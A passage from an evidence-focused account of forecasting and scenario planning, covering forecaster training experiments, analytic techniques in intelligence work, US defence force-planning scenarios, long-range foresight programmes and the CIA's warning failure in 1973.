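The largest test took place inside the American forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2015. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report that the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned its first-year forecasters to a course on scenarios, a course on probability or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The scenario course taught people to think of more futures, draw decision trees and avoid predicting too much change. According to Collins's *Better forecasting*, it also covered drivers, assumptions, and best and worst cases. The probability course taught people to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates and beware of overconfidence.

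The project also randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams. These are the average Brier scores, by when in a question's life people made the forecast:

| Forecasters | Training | Year 1: first week | Middle two weeks | Last week | Year 2: first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 | – | – | – |
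| Alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 | – | – | – |
| Team | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

The scale for these scores is twice that of the Brier scores given earlier, because the project added the error on "yes" to the error on "no". Someone who always answered 50% to yes-or-no questions would score 0.50.

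Over the whole first year, people with scenario training forecast better than people with none, and people with probability training did better still. Neither gap is likely to be due to chance. Most of the gain from scenario training came in the first week of a question. It had disappeared by the middle weeks, and in the last week the scenario-trained teams did slightly worse than the untrained ones. Thinking of more futures may help mainly before much evidence has arrived, but this is a guess.

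For the second year the project kept what had worked best and dropped the scenario course. It randomly reassigned the people who had taken that course to either probability training or no training. The untrained group therefore included people who had already learned something about scenarios, which made any advantage of probability training harder to detect. People given probability training still did better than the untrained group over the year. Dropping the weaker course made sense for a team that wanted to win, but it means this comparison of scenario and probability training rests on 85 questions from a single year.

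The experiment also tested something narrower than alternative futures analysis. Forecasters had to give a probability for each question, and the questions stayed open for 102 days on average. Nobody wrote a set of futures for a planner, chose indicators or prepared a decision. The scenario course warned people that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes should not add up to more than 100%, and some of its benefit may have come from that warning.

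### Why detailed futures add up to more than 100%

*Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock's 2005 book, describes scenario exercises he ran with political experts in the hope that considering more possibilities would make the hedgehogs think more like foxes. Imagining a future made it seem more likely. The effect was stronger for experts than for non-experts, and stronger for futures that involved change than for those in which things stayed the same. After the experts had worked through several mutually exclusive futures, their probabilities added up to well over 100%, and more detailed scenarios pushed the total higher.

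Foxes, who had been the better forecasters, were the most susceptible to the scenario exercises. The limited evidence on accuracy suggests that the exercises made forecasts worse, especially the foxes'. An open mind helps when weighing evidence, but the foxes were giving weight to scenarios they had been asked to imagine.

Logically, detail should have the opposite effect. An invasion that follows a failed harvest and an attempted coup cannot be more likely than an invasion, because the harvest and the coup must happen too. But they also supply reasons for the invasion, which makes the story easier to believe. Suppose the commander's staff puts the chance of invasion at 10%. Asked about particular stories, it might give 7% to an invasion after peace talks collapse, 6% to one after a shooting at the border with no talks under way, and 5% to one with neither. Each figure is below 10%, but they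 add up to 18%.

Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) cites earlier experiments in which students estimated the chance of terrorism. When the question separated attacks by Al Qaeda from attacks by anyone else, the two estimates added up to 2.4 times the estimate for terrorism as a whole.

When probabilities add up to more than 100%, the simplest correction is to divide each one by the total. Suppose the staff first gives an exercise a 70% chance, an incursion 20% and an invasion 10%. After writing vivid accounts of the two attacks, it leaves the exercise at 70% but raises the incursion to 45% and the invasion to 35%, for a total of 150%. Dividing each figure by 1.5 gives 47%, 30% and 23%.

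The probabilities now add up, but the estimated chance of invasion has more than doubled since the morning, although no new report has come in. Dividing by the total removes the surplus, but dramatic scenarios keep their advantage over dull ones. When Tetlock confronted his experts with their errors, the hedgehogs tended to return to the probabilities they had given before the exercise, while the foxes moved towards the proportions they had formed during it. Here, unlike in most cases, keeping the earlier estimates was probably better.

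An exciting scenario can lead a staff to overestimate the chance of an invasion. To guard against this, the staff can write down its probabilities before it writes the scenarios. Afterwards it should change a figure only if someone can name what a scenario revealed, such as a road that nobody had thought an army could use.

Scenario exercises did partly correct people's tendency to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were. Tetlock found that after people imagined how the past could have unfolded differently, their recollections moved closer to what they had originally said. But the probabilities they gave to the imagined histories added up to more than 100%.

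### What scenarios do to confidence

Paul Schoemaker, who wrote some of the most cited papers on scenario planning, thought that this flaw could offset another bias, overconfidence. People are usually overconfident, so when they give a range for next year's sales, the range is too narrow. A detailed story that makes an extreme result seem likelier than it should may widen the range towards its proper width.

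In a 1993 paper he tested the idea on business students, who gave ranges for quantities such as a firm's profit margin or market share. The ranges widened after the students used scenarios, but the experiment had no control group, so thinking about the question a second time may have been enough to widen them. Kuhn and Sniezek used a control group in 1996 and got the opposite result. Psychology students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their fifty-year forecasts of quantities such as Chicago's murder rate than students who had read none.

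The plausibility of the stories may explain part of the difference. Schoemaker writes in a later article for managers that asking people why an extreme result might happen can shrink their ranges, because they do not believe their own reasons. A planner who presents a far-fetched scenario could therefore leave a minister surer that nothing unusual will happen.

A wider range is an improvement only if the old one was too narrow. The Canadian intelligence analysts whose forecasts Mandel and Barnes checked were underconfident, so a method that made them more doubtful would have made their forecasts worse. To learn whether wider ranges are better, researchers would have to compare many ranges with what happened, and the outcome for Chicago's murder rate won't be known until the 2040s.

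### Experts and real investments

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied practitioners rather than students. They ran workshops at three American transport agencies that were choosing investments for the next 30 years. The participants, who included freight company executives and government planners, judged each project a few days before the workshop, again after a morning spent on one scenario, and a third time after seeing the results from all the scenarios.

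Between the first and last rounds, experts changed 55% of their judgements in some way at a state transport department and 69% at an ocean port. Their overall confidence did not rise or fall, and at the port it averaged 81% both before and after. The morning's scenario affected the direction of change. Among the port judgements that changed after one scenario, 63% moved in favour of a project if the group had found it useful in that scenario, and 69% moved against it if the group had found it wasteful. Experts who had been certain at the start were about half as likely to change their judgement as the rest.

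In the third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose how to fund 13 types of infrastructure. Their options ranged from naming specific projects now to setting money aside for later. The share choosing specific projects fell from 65% to 50%, while the share choosing one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%.

This is the best evidence that scenarios affect the choices of experienced people, and the effect is in the direction advocates would hope for. But it has two large weaknesses. First, Phadnis and colleagues could not set up a control group because the agencies wanted everyone's advice, and some people would have given a slightly different answer a few days later without any workshop. Second, participants may have learned which answer the organisers considered wise. The workshop had them discuss which projects were useful in every scenario and which depended on the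 future, and the questionnaire told them how flexible each option was.

The single-scenario result is a reason to worry about circulating scenarios one at a time. The organisers assigned experts to scenarios at random, and the experts' judgements then shifted towards projects that suited the scenario they had been given. A defence minister who reads only the sabotage scenario may want guards for power stations, while a colleague who reads only the invasion scenario may want mines. The evidence for this shift is a little circular, because the same people voted on which projects were useful in a scenario and then gave the judgements that shifted.

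Three of the researchers later summed up the field for managers in *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. They say there is almost no evidence that scenario planning affects executives' judgement, and that the few experiments had conflicting results.

### Competing hypotheses

After the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken reports of Iraqi weapons, Congress required American intelligence agencies to use structured analytic techniques. One of the best known is Richards Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts write the hypotheses across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side. They mark each cell from +2 to −2 to show how consistent the evidence is with the hypothesis. They then add up only the minus marks and treat the hypothesis with the fewest as the most likely.

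The rule is meant to stop analysts collecting support for a favourite hypothesis, but it does so by ignoring supporting evidence altogether. Mandel and colleagues give the example of one hypothesis with four marks of +2 and one of −2, and another with marks of 0, 0, +1, 0 and −1. The second wins because it has less evidence against it, although almost nothing supports it. The grid also leaves out the base rate, so a hypothesis that was very unlikely to begin with starts level with the others.

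People who read the evidence in the same way can also reach opposite conclusions because of small differences in how they score it. Suppose three officers agree that five reports count mildly against an exercise and that three reports count more strongly against an invasion. All three mark each of the five reports −1, so the exercise totals −5. The first officer marks each of the three reports on invasion −2, for a total of −6, and concludes that an exercise is likelier. The second marks two of them −2 and one −1, and gets a tie. The third reserves −2 for near-impossibility, marks all three −1, and concludes that an invasion is likelier.

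Mandel and colleagues tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. A randomly chosen half learned the technique first and used it on the problem. The other half worked on the problem as they liked and learned the technique afterwards. The analysts had to give the probability that a captured man belonged to each of four tribes in an invented region. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe, such as speaking a certain language or having a job, and which of these characteristics the man had. Bayes' rule gives answers of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31% if the characteristics are treated as independent.

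| | Used the technique | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Average error per probability, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between ratings of the clues and their real value | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Analysts who used the technique were slightly less accurate than those who did not, though with 25 people in each group the difference could be due to chance. Given the uncertainty in the result, the technique could improve accuracy by about two points at most. Both groups also gave the four tribes probabilities that added up to far more than 100%, as Tetlock's experts had done with their scenarios.

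The technique helped analysts see which clues were informative, but they did not turn that knowledge into better probabilities. Among the people who used it, those who rated the clues well were hardly more accurate than those who rated them badly, whereas in the other group the good raters were more accurate. This may be because the grid makes analysts compare hypotheses one clue at a time and then offers only a crude sum to combine the clues.

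Adjusting the analysts' probabilities afterwards improved accuracy far more. The researchers made each analyst's four probabilities add up to 100% by subtracting roughly the same amount from each, and the average error fell by 35%. Dividing each probability by the total worked slightly better. Also averaging across all 50 analysts brought the total reduction in error to 61%, from 23 points to 9. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three analysts.

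About two-thirds of that 61% improvement was available to people who knew nothing. Someone who ignored every clue and wrote 25% for each tribe would have been off by 13.5 points on average, a smaller error than either group's uncorrected answers. Averaging many sets of answers that each add up to 100% pulls them towards 25%, and the researchers saw the same effect when they averaged random numbers. But averaging random numbers never put the tribes in the right order, whereas averaging the analysts' answers did so increasingly well as the group grew. This shows that the analysts did know something, though it was hard to see in any one person's figures.

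One objection to the experiment is that real intelligence problems do not come with exact percentages and a complete list of hypotheses. Mandel and colleagues reply that a technique that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a less clear-cut one. That reply is convincing about weighing evidence, but many advocates value the technique because it makes analysts write down explanations they would otherwise have missed. The researchers supplied all four hypotheses, so the experiment could not detect that benefit if it exists.

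### Techniques in daily use

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND review by Artner, Girven and Bruce, lists the main earlier tests, which gave mixed results. In a 2000 study, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one of two experiments and had little effect in the other. In 2004 researchers at Mitre, a non-profit research company, found that analysing competing hypotheses reduced the tendency to favour evidence for existing beliefs, but only among people without an intelligence background. In other studies, devil's advocacy sometimes made people more confident in the view under attack.

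The RAND researchers then read 63 reports published in 2013 and 2014 by the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council. Eighteen showed some use of a structured technique, most often alternative scenarios. These reports considered a wider range of outcomes, while the others mostly assumed that current trends would continue.

This is partly true by definition, since writing alternative scenarios means considering several outcomes. The analysts had also chosen whether to use a technique, and those who did may have had more time or a more open question. Artner and colleagues did not judge accuracy and describe the study as a pilot. Its most useful finding is that most of the reports with scenarios did not explain where the scenarios had come from, and that the indicators meant to show which future was arriving were sometimes too general to observe or measure.

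Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock made a more general criticism in 2018. They argued that biases come in opposing pairs, so a technique that counters overconfidence can cause underconfidence, and that nobody was measuring whether the techniques overcorrected. They also doubted that breaking a judgement into many small ratings makes it more reliable, because analysts can differ on every rating. The three officers with their grid show how that can happen. The critique shows that agencies had no way of noticing if the techniques did harm, though not that they did. Mandel and colleagues found that many intelligence professionals had assumed there was nothing to lose by using them.

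### Foresight and profits

Companies and civil ministries use a looser version of the same methods, which they call foresight. fp21, an American group that works on how governments make foreign policy, reviewed more than 100 books and articles for *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*. It found strong evidence for trained human forecasters and for statistical models, but little for foresight. The group advises caution about foresight rather than rejecting it, because so few people have looked for such evidence.

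Researchers judged in 2008 how much foresight each of 70 firms needed and how much it practised, then compared the firms' profitability in 2015. Firms whose practice matched their need had an average profitability of 16%. Firms that practised one level less than they needed averaged 10%, as did firms that practised one level more.

The gap would be enormous if foresight caused it, but nobody assigned firms to practise more or less foresight. A well-run company probably judges correctly how much planning it needs, and also controls its costs and hires good people, so it would be more profitable even if the planning did nothing. The explanation that firms do better when their foresight matches their needs also relies on a measure of need created for it, which is hard for an outsider to check. The result is worth testing in an experiment before a company spends money on a foresight department.

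Other studies that fp21 reviewed are weaker. A survey of 66 large firms concluded that firms with foresight practices tend to use foresight in their strategy, which is nearly a tautology. In another study, only about a third of firms said that their foresight work clearly gave them insight into changes around them. Follow-up studies are rarer and less favourable. Twenty years after a scenario exercise on New Zealand's health system, participants recalled that people had discussed the scenarios briefly and then forgotten them. A year after a workshop on farming in Mali, 92% of participants agreed that it had helped them build relationships, but the researchers saw no obvious change in policy.

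Advocates wrote many of the case studies, and some researchers in the field also work as foresight consultants. People who earn their living from a method have little reason to test whether it works, because a failed test would hurt their business more than having no test.

### A test that the method could fail

Practitioners answer most of these findings by arguing that accuracy is the wrong measure. Heuer and Pherson responded to Tetlock's experiments by saying that intelligence agencies use scenarios to outline several futures policymakers may have to face, not to predict. A review quoted by fp21 goes further, saying that foresight "cannot predict the future nor reduce uncertainty".

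Scenarios without probabilities can't fairly be judged on forecast accuracy. They can't be given a Brier score, and a scenario that did not come true may still have led a ministry to buy the right radar. But their usefulness can still be tested. If scenarios help people prepare, people who use them should be better prepared than similar people who don't. Attendance, satisfaction and mentions in official documents do not measure this, because a useless exercise could score well on all of them.

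Researchers can measure how analysis affects decisions. In one experiment that fp21 cites, people were more likely to avoid the worst outcome when the same kind of analysis emphasised worst cases than when it emphasised the most likely case. But always preparing for the worst is wasteful, so a better measure is the total loss from a decision, including resources used on needless preparation.

A staff college could run such a trial. It would randomly assign groups of officers to spend two days either on scenarios and indicators or on their ordinary planning, so that extra time could not explain the result. Each group would commit its budget before an umpire drew the future that happens. This would sometimes be a future that no group had written, and often one in which little happens. Without these quiet futures, any method that frightened people into preparing would look effective. The umpire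 would then release reports over several rounds, and the groups could respond to them.

The college could also collect each group's futures and indicators in a sealed envelope before the umpire's draw. Every group would be allowed the same number of futures. Judges would later count how often each set contained something close to what happened, how many rounds ahead the indicators gave warning, and how often they gave false warnings. The method would fail if the scenario groups paid as much as the others, or if their futures and warnings were no better than those the ordinary planners wrote down when asked.

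Testing this would take a fairly large trial. Suppose half the ordinary groups were caught unprepared, and scenarios cut that to 30%. The college would need about 90 groups on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 on each side, it would probably miss the difference. A college could reach those numbers by repeating the exercise with each year's classes, and it would learn more than it would from another satisfaction survey.

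A third set of groups should get only good probability forecasts. Forecasters have shown that they can be accurate, but not that their accuracy improves decisions. According to fp21, researchers who followed up the intelligence agencies' own forecasting tournament found virtually no evidence that analysts had used even its most accurate forecasts in their reports.

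## Defence planning and long-range foresight

Nobody has run such a trial on a whole defence ministry, so the evidence about planning over decades comes from the history of organisations that have tried it. The US Department of Defense, which uses imagined wars to decide how large a force to pay for, has the fullest public record.

### What a force-planning scenario specifies

A force-planning scenario describes one possible war in enough detail for planners to work out what they would need to win it. According to *The U.S. Department of Defense's Planning Process* (Mazarr, Best and colleagues, 2019), planners must settle the enemy's aims and weapons, the allies' contributions, the foreign bases American forces may use, the warning time and the length of the war. They also define success and choose a concept of operations, meaning how the force would fight. Unlike a war plan, which is for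 the forces that exist today, a force-planning scenario is usually set after the current five-year budget programme ends, often about twenty years ahead.

Suppose the border ministry's invasion scenario has twelve enemy brigades crossing the frontier, and its planners think one defending brigade can hold off three. They need four brigades at the front and two more to replace losses. The ministry has also promised to keep one brigade on a mission abroad, which takes three because while one is away, another prepares and another recovers. The army needs nine brigades if it must do both jobs at once, but only six if the ministry can end the mission and bring everyone home when the invasion starts. A reader of the scenario would probably not notice the assumption about the mission, though it changes the requirement by three brigades.

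The American counterpart is the number of wars that the forces must be able to fight at once. After the Cold War, planners measured the force mainly against two regional wars, with Iraq and North Korea. Strategists defend planning for a second war by arguing that an enemy might attack while American troops are busy elsewhere. The two wars' peak demands add up if the wars start close together with little warning, but troops can move from one to the other if they start far enough apart. Participants told Mazarr and colleagues that moving a deadline for victory by a few weeks had greatly changed the forces required.

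Planners rarely examine how likely two wars are to coincide. If each has a 2% chance of starting in any year and they are independent, both will start in the same year about once in 2,500 years, and forces for the second are hard to justify. If the outbreak of one raises the chance of the other to 20%, both will start in the same year about once in 250 years. Having the extra forces may also deter the second enemy, lowering that 20%. People who disagree about the two-war standard mostly disagree about this conditional probability, which is missing from the scenarios.

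### Why the services fight over scenarios

A full planning cycle takes 18 to 24 months. Civilian policy staff write a scenario and negotiate it with the rest of the department. The Joint Staff, the headquarters that works for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, then decides how to fight the war and lists the forces. After that, the services run simulations that can take another year or more. The department has time for only a few scenarios, so each service knows it gets "one shot", as Mazarr and colleagues put it, and pushes for the version of the scenario that most needs its own forces.

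Warning time is an obvious point of dispute between the armed services. With two days' warning, only forces that are already nearby or can fly in will affect the first battle, which favours an air force, while two months gives an army time to ship its tanks. Either figure can be put forward honestly, since nobody knows how much warning there will be in twenty years.

In *Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon* (2019), a monograph from the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, Michael Fitzsimmons describes the Pentagon's scenario planning, which he worked on as an official and a consultant. When officials couldn't agree whether a mission belonged to the Army or the Marines, they gave some of it to each. The managers kept saying that the scenarios were only starting points for analysis, but the services fought over the assumptions as if they were permanent. They often had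 reason to, because the department put so much effort into writing scenarios that it had little left for varying them.

The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, argues that defence reviews after 1993 added new missions to the old regional wars and so let the services justify programmes they already had. It also argues that real operations and budget cuts changed the forces more than planning policy did. The services still behave as though the choice of scenarios matters. RAND's *Force Planning Scenarios, 1945–2016*, a history Eric Larson wrote for the Army, also identifies ways the Army could influence which scenarios the Department of Defense chooses.

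### Wars that the approved set left out

In the seventy years Larson covers, the Army fought several wars for which the approved scenarios had not prepared it. In June 1950 it was preparing for a third world war against the Soviet Union. Planners expected air and sea power to hold the enemy off while the country built an army of millions. When North Korea invaded the South, the United States needed ground troops within days. The Army grew from about 590,000 soldiers to about 1.55 million in a year, but it was still short of trained men in the war's last winter. *Davy Crockett and the Boy Scouts* (2024) describes how a patrol leader named Sullivan was sent a 46-year-old mess sergeant to lead men in combat. Sullivan reassigned him to the company kitchen. He also received only two barely trained recruits to replace four veterans.

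In the 1960s planners allowed for large wars in Europe and Asia and a small one somewhere else. Vietnam began as the small war, and by 1969 more than half a million American troops were fighting in it. The planners had allowed for such a war but badly misjudged its size and length.

By contrast, American planners had measured their forces against a war in Iraq for a decade. In 2003 those forces took Baghdad in three weeks, but they then stayed for more than eight years. Mazarr and colleagues argue that planners who prepare for a named enemy generally concentrate on the fighting and neglect what follows.

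The Obama administration decided to stop sizing the Army for long occupations, and the Department of Defense turned towards air and sea warfare in the western Pacific. Many experts thought a ground war between major armies was highly implausible. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea, and the Islamic State overran much of northern Iraq. The department's recent force-sizing work had addressed neither threat. In 2015 RAND researchers concluded that the planned cuts would leave the Army too small for the country's commitments, and urged the department to pause the cuts.

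Robert Gates, defence secretary from 2006 to 2011, liked to say of American predictions of the next war since Vietnam that "We have never once gotten it right." He overstated the case, since Iraq was in the approved pair of scenarios. The wars that happened are also a biased sample. The United States prepared for decades to fight the Soviet Union in Germany and North Korea in a second invasion, and neither attacked, perhaps because of those preparations. A fairer test is how well the force coped with a war outside the set of scenarios and how fast the planners adjusted. By that test the Korean War was a disaster at first, and Mazarr and colleagues think the response to Russia in eastern Europe was too slow.

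Planners can identify the right enemy and still misjudge the war. A RAND review for the US Air Force found that predictions before great-power wars were often mistaken about who would fight, how long the war would last and what the world would look like afterwards. Lee (2025) writes in *Beyond The Taiwan Scenario* that American planning has narrowed to a single case, a short and decisive war over a Chinese landing on Taiwan. A force that can win that war may still run out of missiles, ships or trained people in a long one, although defenders of the single case see it as the worst case.

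### Three official futures that went unused

In 2002 the Pentagon set up a joint process for writing scenarios, partly because planners were relying on a single pair of scenarios, wars with Iraq and North Korea. The first scenarios included variables that analysts could change to see, for example, what would happen if an ally refused the use of its bases. Analysts made little use of the variables, and in 2005 officials simplified the scenarios and dropped them. This dismayed some participants, who thought the purpose of the exercise was to vary the assumptions.

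The process came closest to alternative futures analysis around 2010, when its staff wrote three futures, each with a different combination of wars and smaller operations spread over about a decade. The 2010 defence review used them to set the size of the force. In April 2011 President Obama told the department to find another $400 billion in savings over ten years. Officials had to decide which missions to give up and which forces to keep, the kind of decision the three futures were written to help with.

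According to Fitzsimmons, two offices instead ran competing analyses using current war plans and operations. Both offices also helped to run the scenario process, so they knew what they were leaving out. Editors cut every mention of the process from the new planning guidance. Later that year the department's leaders met for a large tabletop wargame, using scenarios the staff had cobbled together from several sources. Fitzsimmons judges that the three futures had little influence on the resulting strategy or budget.

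The futures were too complex to discuss easily in a meeting of a couple of dozen senior people. Many commanders also thought them speculative and inferior to their own war plans. The defence secretary dealt with current operations every day but with scenarios only a few times a year. Gates signed none of the three documents that set out the futures and left them to his deputy. He, his predecessor and his successor all leave the process out of their memoirs.

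The department's office for cost and programme analysis also largely withdrew in 2011 and disbanded the team that simulated whole campaigns. Senior officials distrusted the simulations because nobody could see which assumptions drove the results and because the models failed simple tests in which analysts changed an input. In 2017 the Joint Staff disbanded the team that worked out how to fight each scenario.

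Fitzsimmons thinks the process did work for choosing weapons and equipment, where engineers need a lot of agreed detail about a few cases. He thinks leaders choosing a strategy instead need many rough cases that they can alter quickly. His evidence is his own experience as an insider and interviews with more than a dozen officials, and he offers no outside test of his diagnosis. Mazarr and colleagues reached a similar view, also from interviews. They recommend that a small team constantly write rough scenarios and pass the interesting ones on for fuller study. They also note that quick wargames have become more common since 2014.

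Nichiporuk (2005), in *Alternative Futures and Army Force Planning*, had taken a different approach. He worked out the tasks that each of six futures would require, designed a type of army for each, and looked for features common to all of them. This is a sensible way to find safe purchases, though features that help in every future may not be enough for the worst one. A good design also does not guarantee that the force will be built. A leader of the Army After Next project, which studied future warfare in the 1990s, admits in War on the Rocks that his team won its arguments on paper but never got real units out of them.

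### Global Trends

The US National Intelligence Council published seven editions of *Global Trends* between 1997 and 2021, about one for each presidential term. They covered roughly the next fifteen to twenty years, and most described a few alternative futures. The 2021 edition had five for 2040. In the first, democracies led by the United States recover their strength. In the second, the international system drifts without a leader. In the third, the United States and China compete while trading heavily, and in the fourth, the world splits into self-sufficient blocs. In the fifth, a global food crisis forces countries to cooperate.

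The council gave the worlds no probabilities, so they have no accuracy scores, but it asked academics to review its first four editions before it wrote the 2012 one. The reviewers thought the series usually had the direction of change right and the speed wrong. China, for instance, had risen faster than the council expected. They also wanted more about the United States' own role, which the council had treated almost as a constant, and more about crises. In the 2004 edition, for example, the council did not foresee the 2008 financial crisis.

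Global Trends, the US National Intelligence Council's series of long-range reports, is best known for anticipating a pandemic. One scenario in the 2017 edition describes a disease that cuts travel and slows trade in 2023. Covid-19 arrived three years earlier. But epidemiologists had warned of a pandemic for years, so the council deserves only modest credit. The warning also did little good. The United States had used up much of its emergency stock of masks in the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced them by 2020.

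The 2008 edition came nearest to providing indicators by listing preconditions for each world, such as Western protectionism and a firmer partnership between China and Russia for a world in which the West loses its leading position. These would have been good signs to watch, but later editions did not report which had occurred. The 2021 worlds have had no such follow-up either. China's share of American imports has fallen steeply since 2017, which fits a world of separate blocs better than one of heavy trade between rivals, and a yearly note could have pointed that out.

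In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced the closure of the Strategic Futures Group, the council office that wrote the series. Her office said the draft of the next edition broke professional standards and served a political agenda contrary to the president's priorities, but did not release the draft, so outsiders could not judge the accusation.

### The Coast Guard after September 2001

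In 1998 the US Coast Guard began an exercise called Long View, in which officers wrote several scenarios for the next two decades and looked for strategies that would work in most of them. In one scenario, terrorists attacked often and close to home. The needs the officers identified included knowing far more about the ships approaching American ports, which they called maritime domain awareness. The Coast Guard later renamed the exercise Evergreen and repeated it about every four years.

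Officers who took part in Long View say it helped the Coast Guard after the attacks of September 2001, when the service suddenly had to guard ports as well as rescue sailors and catch smugglers. Its leaders already had an idea of what they needed and a shared vocabulary for discussing it. In *Learning from the Future*, Scoblic treats the project as a leading example of what scenarios can do.

The Coast Guard's case is somewhat stronger than Shell's because the service had identified a specific need before the event. It otherwise has the same weaknesses, since the evidence is mostly participants' memories and there is no comparison group. After the attacks, Congress and foreign governments also demanded that ships carry tracking equipment, so the Coast Guard would probably have moved in that direction anyway. Researchers could learn more from documents from 1999 to 2001. If the Coast Guard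 requested money to track ships before the attacks, and did so because of Long View, the scenarios changed a decision. If the proposal was set aside, the attacks were probably the main reason the service later pursued ship tracking.

Evergreen's public reports describe possible futures and the strategies that suit them, but do not track which future is arriving. Repeating the exercise partly makes up for this, because officers replace the old futures every few years. It still gives them little warning between rounds.

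### Britain, NATO and Singapore

Britain's Ministry of Defence has published *Global Strategic Trends* since the early 2000s. The 2018 edition described four possible worlds in 2050, which differed in whether states kept their power and whether the powerful cooperated or competed. NATO's Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters responsible for the alliance's future forces, issued editions of its *Strategic Foresight Analysis* in 2013, 2017 and 2023. NATO also has a handbook on foresight methods for its staffs.

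Singapore's defence ministry took up Shell's scenario-planning method in the late 1980s, and by the mid-1990s a scenario office was serving the whole government. The government started its Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme in response to a terrorist plot that police uncovered in 2001 and the SARS epidemic of 2003. The programme's analysts use software to search large numbers of reports for early signs of trouble. The government also set up a Centre for Strategic Futures in 2009.

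| Programme | Public output | Public follow-up of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Global Trends | Trends and alternative worlds, with preconditions in 2008 | General review of past editions, no tracking |
| Evergreen | Futures and strategies | None, but new futures every few years |
| Britain | Trends, worlds and implications for defence | None |
| NATO | Trends and a guide to method | New editions, no tracking of futures |
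| Singapore | National scenarios, partly public | Continuous scanning inside government, results mostly secret |

Singapore is the only one of the five with a permanent monitoring system. Outsiders can't tell how well it works, because most accounts come from officials who built or ran it. Singapore's small government, with the same party in power since 1959, can also keep a programme going more easily than most. The other programmes may have secret lists of indicators, but their published editions show little trace of them.

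### Why nobody watches

Planners usually write scenarios for an event, such as a defence review or a new president's first months. After the event, the team moves to other work. A full exercise can take from two weeks to several months, by Mitchell's estimate, and commanders who have already made time for one will be reluctant to give more.

Evidence about the distant future also arrives slowly. Suppose each year brings one independent sign that is 1.5 times as likely in one future as in another. After ten years the evidence favours the first future by about 58 to 1. An officer on a two-year posting would see evidence favouring it by only 2.25 to 1, which is hardly worth reporting to a minister. Someone has to record the signs for the whole decade, but few armed forces leave an officer in one job that long.

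The effort of agreeing on scenarios also discourages people from revising them. When an approved scenario has taken two years of bargaining, an officer who reports that its assumptions have failed reopens the dispute, and a service whose budget depends on it has reason to resist. The report may also embarrass ministers if it implies that their policy is failing. An office that publishes futures runs less risk of these conflicts if it keeps the futures vague.

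Some planners have revised their plans as conditions changed, though they are exceptions. In 1989 and 1990 the American command responsible for the Middle East replaced a Soviet invasion of Iran with an Iraqi attack on Iraq's neighbours as its main planning scenario. It was rehearsing that war in July 1990, days before Iraq invaded Kuwait. The Dutch Delta Programme, which has a group of experts on sea level, is another example. In both cases, a named person or group was responsible for monitoring conditions, and the plan could be changed in response. Assumption-Based Planning includes signposts for the same reason, and Davis's RAND review recommends that planners identify in advance the adaptations they may need and the signals that should trigger them.

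RAND's *Forecasting Demand for U.S. Ground Forces* uses a model to project wars, their aftermaths and American ground interventions for each year from 2017 to 2040 under several scenarios. It also identifies factors that could serve as early warning indicators. The yearly projections are definite enough for planners to check against events, and nine years of them can already be checked.

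## Indicators in intelligence warning

Warning staffs check their indicators every day, while planners who look twenty years ahead seldom revisit theirs. For a few crises, the public record shows which futures the analysts considered, how they interpreted the indicators, and whether anyone acted in time.

### Egypt and Syria, October 1973

In the first days of October 1973, Egypt had an army along the Suez Canal, facing the Israeli troops who occupied Sinai, and Syria had moved several divisions up to the Golan Heights. A source in Syria had also given the CIA what he said was a detailed plan for a Syrian attack. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, asked whether the agency believed the source. NHPR's *The CIA And The Hazards Of Middle East Forecasting* describes how Richard Kovar, the agency's leading Middle East analyst, wrote the answer with his colleagues. They said that an attempt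 to retake the Golan had "no hope of success" and would cripple the Syrian army, and that President Assad was too cautious to try it.

Egypt had held exercises at the canal in the previous two years, and analysts took this build-up for another exercise. On 5 October 1973 a CIA bulletin said that the exercise might be larger and more realistic than earlier ones but did not look like preparation for an offensive. Egypt and Syria attacked the next afternoon. An American post-mortem that December described the evidence as "plentiful" and "ominous" (quoted in CIA, 2012). According to Penney's *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, it found the analysts' conclusions "starkly" wrong.

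The American analysts' mistake, like the Israelis', was to leave a limited war for political ends off their list of possible futures. CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* says that the agency's analysts did not explore the possibility that leaders might go to war for political objectives even at the risk of losing. Kovar therefore treated a sound forecast, that Syria would lose, as evidence that the war plan was not serious. The forecast is evidence against a war of conquest, but much weaker evidence against a war meant to restart negotiations, which a government can lose on the battlefield and still find worthwhile.

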